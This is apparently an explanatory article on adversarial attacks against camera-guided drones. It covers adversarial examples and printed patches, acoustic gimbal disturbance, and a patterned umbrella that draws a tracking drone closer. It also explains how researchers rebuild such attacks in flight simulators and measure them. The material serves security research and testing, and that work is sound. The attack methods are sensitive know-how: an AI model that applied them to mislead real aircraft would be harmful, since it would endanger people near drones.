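# Attacks on the camera-based perception of drones, and how they are studied in simulation and training

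## How a drone uses its camera, and what counts as an attack on it

A camera-guided drone is an uncrewed aircraft that relies partly on images to work out how far away things are, how it has moved, which objects are in view and, on some drones, where to fly next. The hardware and software that turn images into these estimates form the drone's perception system. An attack on this system is a deliberate change to the scene, the light, the camera's motion or the image data that makes the drone act on wrong estimates. An attacker who changes the scene doesn't need a password or a radio transmitter, because the camera captures the change and passes it to the flight software.

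### From the lens to the motors

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how a racing drone works out its position from camera images. The drone won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and also beat three human world champions. The organisers limited each drone to one forward-facing camera and an inertial measurement unit, a sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. The winning drone's camera takes 90 images a second. Its software crops each image to the area where the next gates should appear, and a neural network marks the pixels that belong to a gate. Another program then finds the gate's corners. Because the team knows the gate's real size, the software can use the positions of the corners in the image to calculate where the camera is relative to the gate.

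An extended Kalman filter then combines this position with the inertial measurements. The filter predicts the aircraft's state from its recent motion, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. A small neural network turns the resulting estimate into motor commands 500 times a second.

*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the more conventional design that came third in the time trial. One program tracks small visual features from frame to frame and combines their movement with inertial data to estimate how the aircraft has moved. This is visual localisation, and its errors add up during a flight. A separate detector finds the gates in the same images, and a Kalman filter uses the gates' mapped positions to correct the drift. A controller then steers the aircraft along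 a route computed before the race.

Most drones have no gates of known size to steer by, so their software needs other information from the image. To avoid trees or buildings, it needs depth, the distance to each visible point, which it can compute from a pair of cameras. An object detector draws labelled boxes around people, vehicles or other things. A tracker draws a box around one chosen object from frame to frame. A policy, a learned function from observations to flight commands, can replace several of these steps. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (Jung, Hong and Yoon, 2025) describes a common form, in which a neural network takes a depth image, plus the distance and direction to the destination, and outputs the velocity the drone should fly.

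A drone can use a very simple rule to turn an estimate into a movement. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) explain in *FlyTrap* that a typical person-following drone turns or shifts to keep the tracker's box in the middle of the image, and flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. The box normally shrinks when the person walks away, so an attacker who makes it shrink draws the drone closer.

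Xie and colleagues divide the control of such a drone into two loops. The outer loop processes the images, estimates distance and decides where to go. The inner loop keeps the aircraft stable while it carries out that decision. *Controller Diagrams*, in the documentation of the widely used autopilot program PX4, shows how the program turns a desired position into movement. An error in position produces a desired velocity, and an error in velocity produces a desired acceleration, which the program converts into a desired thrust and tilt. An error in tilt produces a desired rate of rotation, and the last controller compares that rate with the gyroscope's measurement and corrects the difference.

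A false object in the picture does not affect the gyroscope, so the inner loop keeps working, and a drone under a successful attack can still fly steadily to the wrong place. PX4 also caps the commanded velocity and tilt, which limits how fast a wrong position estimate can move the aircraft. The racing drone of Bahnam and colleagues has no separate inner loop. One network converts the estimated state directly into motor commands, which removes delay but also removes the intermediate stages where a conventional autopilot would apply such limits.

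### What belongs to the subject and what does not

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes digital from physical attacks on a drone's vision. In a digital attack, the attacker alters the image data, for example by inserting frames into a video stream. In a physical attack, the attacker changes what reaches the lens, with a printed pattern, a decoy or projected light.

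A physical attack can also work by moving the camera. Many drones carry the camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to cancel the aircraft's shaking. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used sound to disturb that gyroscope. The mount then corrected for a rotation that had not happened, so the view drifted and the tracker's box moved from its target to a nearby object. Cameras without a gimbal may be vulnerable to a simpler attack. *Giving AI a Headache* (2026) reports that low-frequency sound shook and blurred the image enough to degrade a current object detector, but the experiment tested only one camera model with a fixed sound source, so it gives little idea of the effect on a drone in flight.

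*α³-SecBench* (2026), a test suite for drones steered by language models, lists several ways to give a drone a false picture of its surroundings: patterns that hide an obstacle, false obstacles that trigger a needless evasive manoeuvre, and wrong labels for structures such as power lines.

Other well-known attacks on drones leave the camera image unchanged. In GPS spoofing, an attacker transmits counterfeit satellite signals that make the receiver compute a false position. GPS jamming overwhelms the satellite signals with noise. Radio jamming cuts the link to the operator, after which the drone may hover, fly home or make a forced landing, as Sharifi and colleagues note. The same drone can be exposed to several of these attacks. Jung and colleagues falsified only the position given to their navigation policy, leaving its depth image intact, and showed that this could make the drone fly into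 obstacles.

Acoustic attacks can be attacks on either navigation or perception. Sharifi and colleagues class acoustic interference with the aircraft's own inertial sensors as an attack on navigation. The attack by Li and colleagues exploits the same weakness in the same kind of sensor, but it counts here as an attack on perception because the false information reaches the drone through its camera.

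The definition also excludes accidental faults. Similarly, the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) leaves out design flaws that cause failures without an adversary. On the racing drone, for example, electrical interference from a badly placed cable corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in each of ten recorded flights. The drone still completed the course with half its frames damaged. In the flight with 75% damage, it covered more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed one gate and hit the next.

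Bahnam and colleagues attribute this tolerance to a series of checks. The network found no gates in the damaged parts of an image, a geometric test rejected corners that did not fit, and the Kalman filter ignored measurements too far from its prediction. These checks work because random damage rarely looks like a gate in a believable place. An attacker would try to create that resemblance, so a drone's tolerance of accidental noise is weak evidence that it can withstand an attack.

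### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker can reach, what they know and what error they want to cause. An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without this information. NIST calls an attacker with full knowledge of the system white-box, and one with minimal knowledge or none black-box. A black-box attacker may still be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between and might, for example, know a model's architecture but not its parameters. Researchers study white-box attacks to learn the worst case, though NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical.

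An attack is untargeted if the attacker wants any error, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. This difference matters a lot for a drone. Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, point out that an untargeted attacker has no control over the outcome and might even improve the model's performance by accident. Their own attack is targeted. It attacks a network that estimates a person's position relative to a very small drone, and the controller uses that estimate to choose the drone's next position.

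| Study | What the attacker reaches | What the attacker knows | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanfeld and colleagues | The scene: a second drone carries a printed pattern into view | All parameters of the network that estimates the person's position | A false position of the attacker's choice |
| Xie and colleagues | The scene: the person whom the drone follows opens a patterned umbrella | The tracker's parameters at the design stage; no inner details of the commercial drones in later tests | A shrinking box, so that the drone approaches |
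| Li and colleagues | The camera's motion: sound disturbs the gimbal | The gimbal's behaviour, from an identical unit; not the tracker's program | A box that moves to another object or, failing that, a lost target |

In the last row, the success rate depends on the attacker's goal. Li and colleagues report that their attack corrupted the tracking in 93.6% of simulated trials. The tracker switched to the other object in 75.0% of trials and lost its target altogether in 18.6%. Either result might satisfy an attacker who only wants to escape, but one who wants the drone to follow someone else succeeds in 75.0% of trials. The attacks also differ in the access they require. The main version of Li and colleagues' attack assumes that someone has already attached a device to the drone, which rules out most passers-by. The umbrella of Xie and colleagues needs nothing on the aircraft, but the drone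 must be following the person who holds it, and the study concentrates on drones within 20 metres.

### The adversarial example

Many attacks on perception use adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. According to NIST, two groups independently found a way to compute such inputs for neural networks in 2013. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. To compute an adversarial example, the attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss.

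Let x be the image, y the correct answer, f the model and L the loss. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), while no pixel changes by more than ε.

The limit ε keeps the change small. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the wrong answer they want and minimises the loss instead.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a solution that takes a single step. Close to x, the loss behaves roughly like a straight line in each pixel, and its slope there is the gradient ∇L, with one entry per pixel. The total rise in the loss is then about the sum, over all pixels, of the slope times the change. Each pixel contributes separately to this sum, so the best choice is to push every pixel as far as the limit allows in the direction that raises the loss:

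δ = ε·sign(∇L).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's slope, +1 or −1, so pixels with steep and shallow slopes all move by the same amount ε.

Such a faint change can have a large effect because small changes to many pixels add up. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.01, about two and a half brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. The attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, so all 10,000 together add 1. If the score was 0.5 below the threshold for a different answer, the answer changes.

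If each pixel instead goes up or down by 0.01 at random, about half the contributions are positive and half negative, so they nearly cancel. The total averages zero and typically deviates from it by 0.0001 times the square root of 10,000, which is 0.01. The chosen change is therefore a hundred times as strong as the random one, although both change each pixel by the same amount. In this simple model the ratio is always the square root of the number of pixels, so it would be 384 for the 384 by 384 greyscale images that the racing drone's gate network takes as input.

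Experiments on real networks of the time confirmed the difference between random noise and a chosen change. With ε at a quarter of the brightness range, the one-step change made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of images of handwritten digits. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training the same type of network on images with random noise of the same size gave almost no protection, as it still failed on 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked images, depending on the kind of noise. Training on attacked images reduced the failures to 17.9%.

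Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear model in the calculation. This explanation has held up less well. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation were right, a normal image and its one-step adversarial version should share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the network's response bends more often along the attacker's direction than along a random one. The formula still finds harmful changes with little computation, but it treats the network's response as a straight line, which is only approximately true. Later methods such as projected gradient descent therefore take many small steps and recompute the slope at each one.

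All these methods need the gradient, which only a white-box attacker can compute directly. NIST describes two options for other attackers. An attacker who can query the model can estimate a useful direction for the change from its outputs, often with fewer than 1,000 queries for an image classifier. An attacker can also compute the change on a substitute model and rely on transfer, the tendency of an attack on one model to work on another. Transfer seems more realistic against a drone in flight, since a bystander can hardly submit hundreds of test images to it.

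### Why a physical pattern must work over many views

An attacker who changes the scene, rather than the image itself, cannot set pixels one by one. Jung and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that attacks on depth images are practical, since they would need precise changes to a great many pixel values. The objection applies to the faint, image-wide changes described above, but it applies less to an adversarial patch, which is a visible pattern computed by optimisation and placed in the camera's view. The patch covers only part of the image but can look like anything within that part.

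*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced patch attacks on image classifiers. One classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers laid a printed patch beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting a picture of a real toaster into test images worked far less well than the computed patch, so merely adding an object of the target class does not explain the effect.

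Camera movement can weaken a printed pattern, a difficulty that digital changes don't face. In the linear example, if the attacker's pattern shifts sideways by one pixel, each change is multiplied by the weight of the neighbouring pixel. If neighbouring weights are unrelated, the effect drops from 1 to about 0.01, the level of random noise. Real networks are less sensitive to such shifts, but *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work in which adversarial images often lost their effect after minor changes of angle, light or scale. Some researchers had concluded that real systems might not be at risk.

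Athalye and colleagues answered with a method they called expectation over transformation. Instead of one image, the attacker considers a whole range T of transformations t that the pattern may undergo on its way to the model: rotation, enlargement, a change of brightness, camera noise. The attacker then maximises the average success over that range:

maximise the average over t in T of log P(wanted answer | t(x′)), minus a penalty for visible change,

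where x′ is the altered image or object and P is the probability that the model assigns to the wanted answer. The computation runs in rounds. In each round the program draws a batch of random transformations, applies them to the current pattern, computes the gradient for each resulting view and moves the pattern along the average. Features that help in one view and hurt in the next cancel out over the rounds, while features that help in most views build up.

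For 1,000 flat images, each under 1,000 random transformations, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer in 96.4% of views on average. For 200 computer-rendered objects with altered surface colours, the average was 83.4%, with wide variation between objects. The researchers also 3D-printed two objects and took 100 photographs of each. The model labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as something else wrong in 16. It labelled a baseball as espresso, the chosen answer, in 59 photographs and correctly in 10. The simulated transformations only approximated the lighting, printing errors and camera noise that affected the printed objects. Making an attack work across a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change.

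Brown and colleagues computed their patch in the same way, averaging over background images and positions as well as rotations and sizes, so that one pattern would work in scenes the attacker had never photographed. The patch transferred less readily to a commercial recognition app whose model they had not used in the computation, where it worked only when it filled a large part of the image.

That limit is serious for attacks on drones because a pattern on the ground takes up fewer pixels as the aircraft climbs. Hanfeld and colleagues dealt with this by putting the patch on a second drone and jointly optimising its pattern, position and size in the victim's image. They measured error as the distance between the network's output and the attacker's chosen position, and on average it was 4% to 42% lower than with two simpler ways of optimising the same things. They tested the result on still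 images not used in the optimisation, so their phrase "full control" applies to the network's predictions and not yet to an aircraft in flight.

In flight, each view depends on how the drone reacted to the previous one, so the views are no longer independent draws from a fixed range. When a misled drone moves closer, the pattern appears larger and at a different angle in the next image, and it has to mislead the drone again from the new position. Xie and colleagues criticise earlier attacks on trackers for ignoring this feedback. Measuring it requires a closed-loop test, in which the drone's reaction determines the next image. The test can use a real aircraft or run the autopilot program with a simulated one.

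## How an attack is rebuilt and measured in a flight simulator

A closed-loop test on a real aircraft is expensive, because a successful attack may end in a crash and estimating the crash rate reliably takes many flights. Aviation rules add to the cost, as Patil, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2024) note in *ROS2-Based Simulation Framework for Cyberphysical Security Analysis of UAVs*. Researchers therefore often rebuild an attack in a flight simulator and keep real flights for questions they can't answer in simulation.

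### One simulated trial

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a patterned board beside a street can make a drone fly into it. The trial starts with a scene, which is a three-dimensional model of the street. Every object in the scene has a shape and a texture, the image that covers its surface. A renderer computes the picture the drone's camera would take from its current position. Many studies use Unreal Engine, a renderer made for video games, with AirSim, a plug-in that adds the aircraft and its sensors. Gazebo, a general robot simulator, comes with its own rendering and physics.

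A physics model works out how the aircraft moves. For vertical motion, Patil and colleagues use the equation

z̈ = g − (f/m)·cos φ·cos θ,

where z̈ is the downward acceleration, g is gravity, f is the total thrust, m is the mass, and φ and θ are the angles at which the aircraft leans sideways and forwards. In a level hover, thrust exactly cancels gravity. If the drone then leans 20° to swerve around a false obstacle and the thrust stays the same, cos φ falls to 0.94 and the aircraft accelerates downwards at about 0.6 metres per second squared. The autopilot has to add thrust to hold its height, so even a simple swerve depends on the flight software.

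That software is often the real autopilot program. In software-in-the-loop simulation, developers compile the flight code for an ordinary computer, and a simulator supplies the sensor readings that would normally come from the aircraft. *SITL Simulator (Software in the Loop)* describes this setup for the open-source autopilot ArduPilot. PX4's *Simulation* lists the messages that the two programs exchange. The simulator sends inertial sensor and satellite receiver readings, and the autopilot returns motor commands, which the physics model uses to compute the next movement. The trial therefore includes the filters and speed limits that would act on a real flight. In hardware-in-the-loop simulation, the same code runs on a real flight controller with the motors blocked.

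PX4 and the simulator run in lockstep, so neither can get ahead of the other. Researchers can therefore run a trial faster than real time, or pause it to examine a single moment. A perception model that runs as a separate program outside this lock can distort the timing. If the model takes 0.2 seconds per image on a busy computer and the drone flies at 10 metres per second, the drone covers 2 metres before the result arrives. The delay, and therefore the distance, could be different on the drone's own computer.

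The programs usually communicate through the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of tools for passing messages between parts of a robot. Each program, or node, publishes messages on named channels called topics and reads the topics it needs. The simulated camera publishes images on one topic. The perception model reads them and publishes a depth map or a box around an object, and a navigation program turns that into a command for the autopilot.

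Some studies use a shorter chain. Jung and colleagues trained their navigation policy in AirSim and ran it through the simulator's programming interface. At each step, their program fetched the inputs from the simulator and sent back the policy's command.

Finally, the researcher logs the flight. The simulator can send the aircraft's true position, attitude and speed alongside the simulated sensor readings, and the researcher can compare the true values with the autopilot's estimates. The difference shows how far the attack misled the drone, and the true flight path shows how the drone moved as a result. A second flight from the same starting point, without the pattern on the board, shows what would have happened anyway.

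### Which tools are still maintained

The original developers of several tools used in the published studies no longer support them. Microsoft created AirSim in 2017 and archived it about five years later. The code remains available but will receive no further updates, according to Microsoft Research's *Aerial Informatics and Robotics Platform*. PX4's *Community Supported Simulators* lists AirSim among the programs that its core developers neither maintain nor test, and ArduPilot's *Using SITL with AirSim* still links to the archived code.

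Version 0.2.0 of Project AirSim, a successor to AirSim, was released in June 2026 and supports Unreal Engine 5.2 and 5.7. Cosys-AirSim, another successor branched from the original code, provides the flight physics in *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026), a test suite for drones guided by vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text.

Gazebo Classic, the older program, has reached the end of its life, and the first version of ROS followed on 23 May 2025, according to Open Robotics' *Gazebo Classic 11 has reached end-of-life*. The current program, called Gazebo, has named releases with fixed support periods. The Gazebo project lists May 2029 as the end of support for Harmonic and May 2031 for Jetty. Support for Ionic ends in December 2026, together with ROS 2 Kilted. Existing copies of Ionic will still run after that, but without bug fixes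 or security updates. Gazebo PMC's *Gazebo Ionic reaching end-of-life in December, 2026* recommends moving to Jetty, which pairs with ROS 2 Lyrical.

| Tool | Job in the trial | Status in December 2026 | Current choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirSim | Scene, camera and physics | Archived | Project AirSim or Cosys-AirSim |
| Gazebo Classic | Scene, camera and physics | End of life | Gazebo Jetty or Harmonic |
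| Gazebo Ionic | Scene, camera and physics | Support ends this month | Gazebo Jetty |
| ROS 1 | Messages between programs | End of life since May 2025 | ROS 2 |
| ArduPilot, PX4 | Autopilot | Maintained | The same |

PX4's core developers also support SIH, a very fast simulator that runs inside the autopilot program. SIH simulates inertial sensors, satellite positioning, air pressure, the magnetic field and airspeed. It has no camera, so it can't show whether an image would produce a false position, though it could show how the autopilot reacts to one.

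A change of simulator can also change the result. AirSim works with Unreal Engine 4, while its successors use version 5, which computes light differently. A pattern that misled a detector in AirSim may look different in a newer simulator. If an AirSim result can't be reproduced in a current simulator, the cause may be the renderer rather than an error in the original work.

### Where the attack enters

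A researcher can introduce an attack at several points between the scene and the autopilot. Introducing it closer to the autopilot tests less of the perception system.

| Where the attack enters | What the trial tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| The texture of an object in the scene | The chain from light and viewing angle to the flight path | Printing, real materials and the real camera |
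| The rendered image | The perception model and everything after it | Whether a pattern in the scene would look like this in each view |
| The depth map or bounding box | Navigation and control | Whether any image would cause this false distance or box |
| The position estimate | Route choice and control | Whether visual localisation and the filters would produce this error |

Where to add the attack depends on the threat model. If the attacker can alter the video stream, the attack belongs in the rendered image. For a printed board, editing the rendered image is only a shortcut. In a common version, which *ALLUDE* (2026) describes, researchers place a plain board in the scene, calculate where its corners lie in the rendered image and paste the computed pattern between them. An error of a couple of pixels in the corners can make the pattern look very different from one frame to the next,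 whereas the print on a real board would stay the same. The pasted pattern also lacks the light and shadow that fall on the board.

A researcher can bypass the image by giving the drone's controller a false depth map or bounding box directly. For example, they might halve the size of a tracker's box and measure how much closer a following drone flies. This tests the controller, but it can't show that an umbrella or any other object would shrink the box by half. It can still rule out an attack, because if no false distance within the sensor's range makes the drone hit an obstacle, no pattern that works by falsifying distance can do so under the same conditions.

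An inserted error should also be one that the rest of the system would allow. Jung and colleagues falsified the position their policy received in AirSim. They also ran PX4 with Gazebo to show how far spoofing could shift the autopilot's Kalman filter estimate, which gave them a realistic size for the error in AirSim.

The framework of Patil and colleagues builds such limits into its attack models, which cover inertial sensors, satellite positioning and cameras. Sound directed at an accelerometer, for example, can shift the estimate of the aircraft's motion only slightly, because the onboard filters suppress much of the false signal and the attacker has only intermittent access to the sensor. In online mode, Gazebo generates the sensor data, and the attack runs as a ROS 2 node connected to the sensor topics. Users can choose when and where the attack starts and how long it lasts, and can cap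 the false signal to keep it below a detection threshold. An offline mode leaves out Gazebo and assumes ideal conditions, which makes it faster for testing route planning or collision avoidance.

The researchers' example of an attack on the inertial sensors shows a weakness of the method. The attack node reads the sensor topic, calculates the effect from the attack model and sends velocity commands that reproduce this effect on the simulated drone. The drone therefore moves as the researchers assumed it would, so the trial can't show whether a real drone would react differently.

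### Computing a pattern inside the simulator

Placing the pattern in the scene as a texture avoids most of these assumptions, but the pattern still has to come from somewhere. The optimisation described earlier needs to know how the loss L changes when the texture T changes. The texture affects the loss only through the image I, so the gradient has two factors:

∂L/∂T = ∂L/∂I · ∂I/∂T.

A white-box attacker can compute the first factor, the effect of each pixel on the loss, from the perception model. The second factor is how each pixel changes when the object's texture changes, which depends on the object's shape and position and on the light. Unreal Engine renders realistic images but doesn't supply this second factor, so it is non-differentiable. AirSim and other simulators that run on it have the same limitation.

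Researchers have therefore usually computed patterns outside the simulator, using ordinary images, and placed the finished pattern in the scene afterwards. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025) show in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* that this can fail. Because the optimisation ignored the scene's lighting and the object's material, the pattern looked different in the simulation and no longer misled the model. Some researchers have approximated how a pattern will appear in the scene by stretching and rotating it in two dimensions, but this works only for flat, roughly rectangular patterns, not for those that wrap around a car or an umbrella.

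A failed attack in such a simulation is hard to interpret. The drone may be robust, or the pattern may have suited an image different from the ones the drone received. This is a serious problem for safety testing, because a developer could conclude from a weak test that the drone is robust.

UNDREAM, the software that Phute and colleagues built, gets the missing factor, how a change in the texture changes the image, from a second renderer, Mitsuba. Mitsuba can calculate this because it is differentiable, but it has no moving scenes or complex weather. UNDREAM first copies the positions of the camera and the object from each Unreal Engine frame into a matching Mitsuba scene. Because the two programs use different axes and describe rotation differently, UNDREAM converts these values so that the object appears in the same place in both images.

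In each round of the attack, Unreal Engine renders frames with the current texture, and the victim model makes predictions on them. The software calculates the loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels, then passes the gradient to Mitsuba. Mitsuba uses it to update the texture, which goes back onto the object in Unreal Engine for the next round.

The gradient is an approximation because half of it comes from the simpler scene in Mitsuba, but the loss comes from the Unreal Engine images in every round. If fog or shadow in the full scene weakens a pattern, the predictions in the next round reflect it. Researchers don't get this feedback if they finish the pattern before placing it in the simulation.

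Phute and colleagues tested the method on one object detector, DETR. Two attack methods, projected gradient descent (PGD) and a variant that adjusts its own step size (Auto-PGD), each reduced classification accuracy from 100% to 9.5%. The researchers measured detection with mean average precision, a score that falls when the model misses objects, puts boxes in the wrong place or reports things that aren't there. The paper's text reports a drop from 100% to 6.9%, but the lowest detection scores in its table are 14.3 for PGD and 15.8 for Auto-PGD.

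The paper describes these attacks as unbounded. The strongest had a budget of 255, which on the usual colour scale from 0 to 255 allows any colour to become any other, so the result could be a pattern that any passer-by would notice. Smaller budgets also had a large effect. At 50, about a fifth of the scale, accuracy fell to 33.0% with both methods, and the detection score was 45.3 with PGD and 40.2 with Auto-PGD.

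These scores are limited evidence of how the attack would affect a drone, because they describe a model's output on rendered sequences and no aircraft reacted to that output. The paper mentions no separate test sequences, so the scores may be better than they would be in an unfamiliar scene. It also gives no score for the older method on the same scenes, so it is unclear how much the link between the renderers adds. The optimisation changed mainly the parts of the object that the camera could see. If a drone swerves, an unchanged side may come into view, and the attack could then stop working.

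UNDREAM's code lets researchers change the weather, light, object and camera path, so it could support a more demanding test. *ALLUDE*, published in July 2026, addresses the same problem and supports more kinds of object and more than one simulator platform. Each paper includes a table of features in which its own software does best. These tables help researchers choose a tool, but they don't show which tool produces patterns that work on a flying drone.

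### Why a misled model may not mislead the aircraft

In an open-loop test, the images are fixed before the model sees them. Researchers compare the model's answers with the correct ones, or its proposed route with one an expert took. Unlike in a closed-loop test, no vehicle responds to these answers. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving systems, calls open-loop tests insufficient for this reason.

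Most research on attacks against driving systems has tested components in isolation. *SoK* (2022) surveyed 63 works on such attacks and defences and found that 90.5% tested a single component and only 25.4% (16 works) tested the effect on the whole vehicle, with some doing both. The likely reason, according to the survey, is that component tests are easier because they need neither a vehicle nor a simulator.

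*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative earlier attacks, all meant to stop a car from detecting an object, in a closed-loop simulation. None of them caused a collision or a traffic violation. The researchers attribute this to attack designs that considered the detector but not the rest of the system. When they took the whole system into account, the attacks became much more effective, so the earlier failures don't show that cars can withstand such attacks.

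An attack that fools a detector in most frames can still be a weak attack on the vehicle. Suppose a pattern hides an obstacle in 90% of frames. A drone approaches at 5 metres per second, its detector processes ten frames a second, and it will stop if it detects the obstacle in any frame between 30 and 10 metres away. The drone covers that distance in 4 seconds, during which the detector processes 40 frames. If the frames were independent, the probability of missing the obstacle in all 40 would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%.

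Successive frames look alike, though, so the detector's errors aren't independent. If it failed in either every frame of an approach or none, the same 90% failure rate would mean that nine out of ten approaches ended in a collision. The open-loop score isn't enough to determine the real collision risk, which could be anywhere between 1.5% and 90%. A closed-loop test can measure it because the test produces the actual sequence of views.

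Feedback can also make an attack more damaging. *ReasonBreak* (2026), another driving study, found that small early deviations can add up and cause later failures, so it counts success differently in the two kinds of test.

In its open-loop tests, an attack counts as successful if any one of several attempts achieves the goal, so the success rate depends strongly on the number of attempts. An attack with a 10% chance of working on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten attempts.

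In the closed-loop tests, the study first measures how far the vehicle strays without an attack, because a simulated vehicle rarely follows its route exactly. It subtracts this normal error from the error under attack to get the excess deviation. The attack succeeds if the average excess deviation stays above a threshold over a continuous stretch of the journey. An average over the whole journey could hide a short but dangerous deviation. If a drone is 2 metres off course for the last 20 steps of a 200-step flight and on course before that, the average is only 0.2 metres over the whole flight but 2 metres over the last 20 steps, which could be enough to hit a wall. A single step would be too short to use, because a deviation there might be momentary noise.

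*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses a stricter standard, under which a system-level attack succeeds only if the model's error passes through the later components and causes the vehicle to fail. By that standard, the UNDREAM results are a promising basis for an attack but don't yet show a successful one.

### Measuring the mission

Accuracy, detection score and the error in a distance estimate are model-level metrics, while mission-level metrics describe what happened to the flight. Anhede and Grimberg measured mission deviation, mission delay and failure rate in a study of attacks on a digital model of the Crazyflie 2.1, a very small quadcopter, in the Webots simulator. They added a constant error, noise or a delay to sensor readings, or interfered with communication. These attacks didn't change camera images, but the same metrics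 would work for attacks that do. For instance, a false obstacle that makes a drone wait may cause a long delay without any deviation or failure. Even minor disturbances had an effect in the study, so Anhede and Grimberg called for robust filtering of sensor data.

*Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* measures partial progress, collisions and efficiency as well as success rate. A human operator first flies each mission in the same simulated environment, and the model's flight is then compared with the human's. The human flight is a more useful standard than a straight line because a person also has to fly around obstacles and look for a good view.

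One metric alone can be misleading. *ASGARD* (2026) tested a learned defence against tampering with a drone's flight commands. When the attack affected one command channel at a time, the drone completed 95% of missions on average, with no crashes and an average drift of about 0.30 metres. When the attack affected all channels at once, the drone completed only 67% of missions and crashed in 10%, yet the drift was slightly smaller, at about 0.26 metres. A reader who saw only the drift would conclude that the combined attack was milder. About 23% of missions under the combined attack therefore ended with neither a crash nor a success, and whether those endings were safe depends on where the drone was.

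Averages over successful flights need similar care, because they leave out the flights that the attack affected most. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) simulated false satellite positions. The drone completed about 98% of missions without an attack, and about 45%, 59% and 67% under three conventional kinds of spoofing. The study compares path lengths only for successful missions, so the comparison excludes more than half of the flights under the most damaging kind of spoofing. Path length is therefore informative only alongside the success rate.

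Failures can also come from the test software. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), which did not involve attacks, had language models fly the same missions on simulated ArduPilot and PX4 aircraft, with 440 trials on each. After excluding trials that a technical fault had stopped or invalidated, the study scored 434 for ArduPilot and 429 for PX4. It traced 13 failures among the scored PX4 trials to a defect in its own program, which reported that a mission had started and then didn't fly it. In 11 of these cases, the model's plan had been correct. In an attack study without control flights, a fault like this could easily be mistaken for a successful attack.

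### How many flights are enough

Suppose a drone faces an attack in 100 simulated flights and never crashes. This doesn't show that its crash rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the flights are independent, the probability of 100 flights without a crash is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. At 95% confidence, the result remains compatible with every crash rate for which this probability is at least 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ ≥ 0.05, so p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

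After 100 flights without a crash, the attack could still cause a crash in up to about 3 of every 100 flights. For larger numbers of crash-free flights, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of flights. A researcher needs 299 such flights to bring the limit below 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%. A single crash in 100 flights raises the limit from 3% to about 4.7%.

A comparison between flights with and without an attack needs even more data. Suppose a drone crashes in 2 of 100 normal flights and in 5 of 100 flights under attack. The crash rate has more than doubled, but chance is a plausible explanation. If the attack had no effect and the seven crashes were spread at random among the 200 flights, at least five would be in the attacked group about 22% of the time.

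These calculations assume that the flights are independent. A simulator that starts from the same position with the same random numbers may produce almost the same flight each time, and 100 such flights provide little more evidence than one. Researchers can avoid this by varying the starting point, wind, light and position of the pattern. The 3% limit then applies only to the range of conditions they chose. If every flight took place at noon in still air, even 3,000 flights without a crash would provide very little evidence about the risk of a crash on a windy evening.

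## False distances and false positions: attacks on stereo depth and visual localisation

Software can compute the distance to an obstacle and the drone's own movement by finding the same point in two pictures and measuring how far it has shifted. The pictures come from two cameras at the same moment when measuring distance, and from one camera a fraction of a second apart when measuring movement. If the software matches two different points, or follows points on a moving object, it computes a false distance or a false position.

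### How two cameras measure distance

Imagine two identical cameras side by side, facing the same way. The distance between them is the baseline b, and f is their focal length in pixels. A point at distance z, offset to the right of the left camera by x, appears f·x/z pixels from the centre of the left image. The right camera sits b further to the right, so the same point appears f·(x − b)/z pixels from the centre of its image. The difference between the two positions is the disparity:

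disparity = f·x/z − f·(x − b)/z = f·b/z, so z = f·b/disparity.

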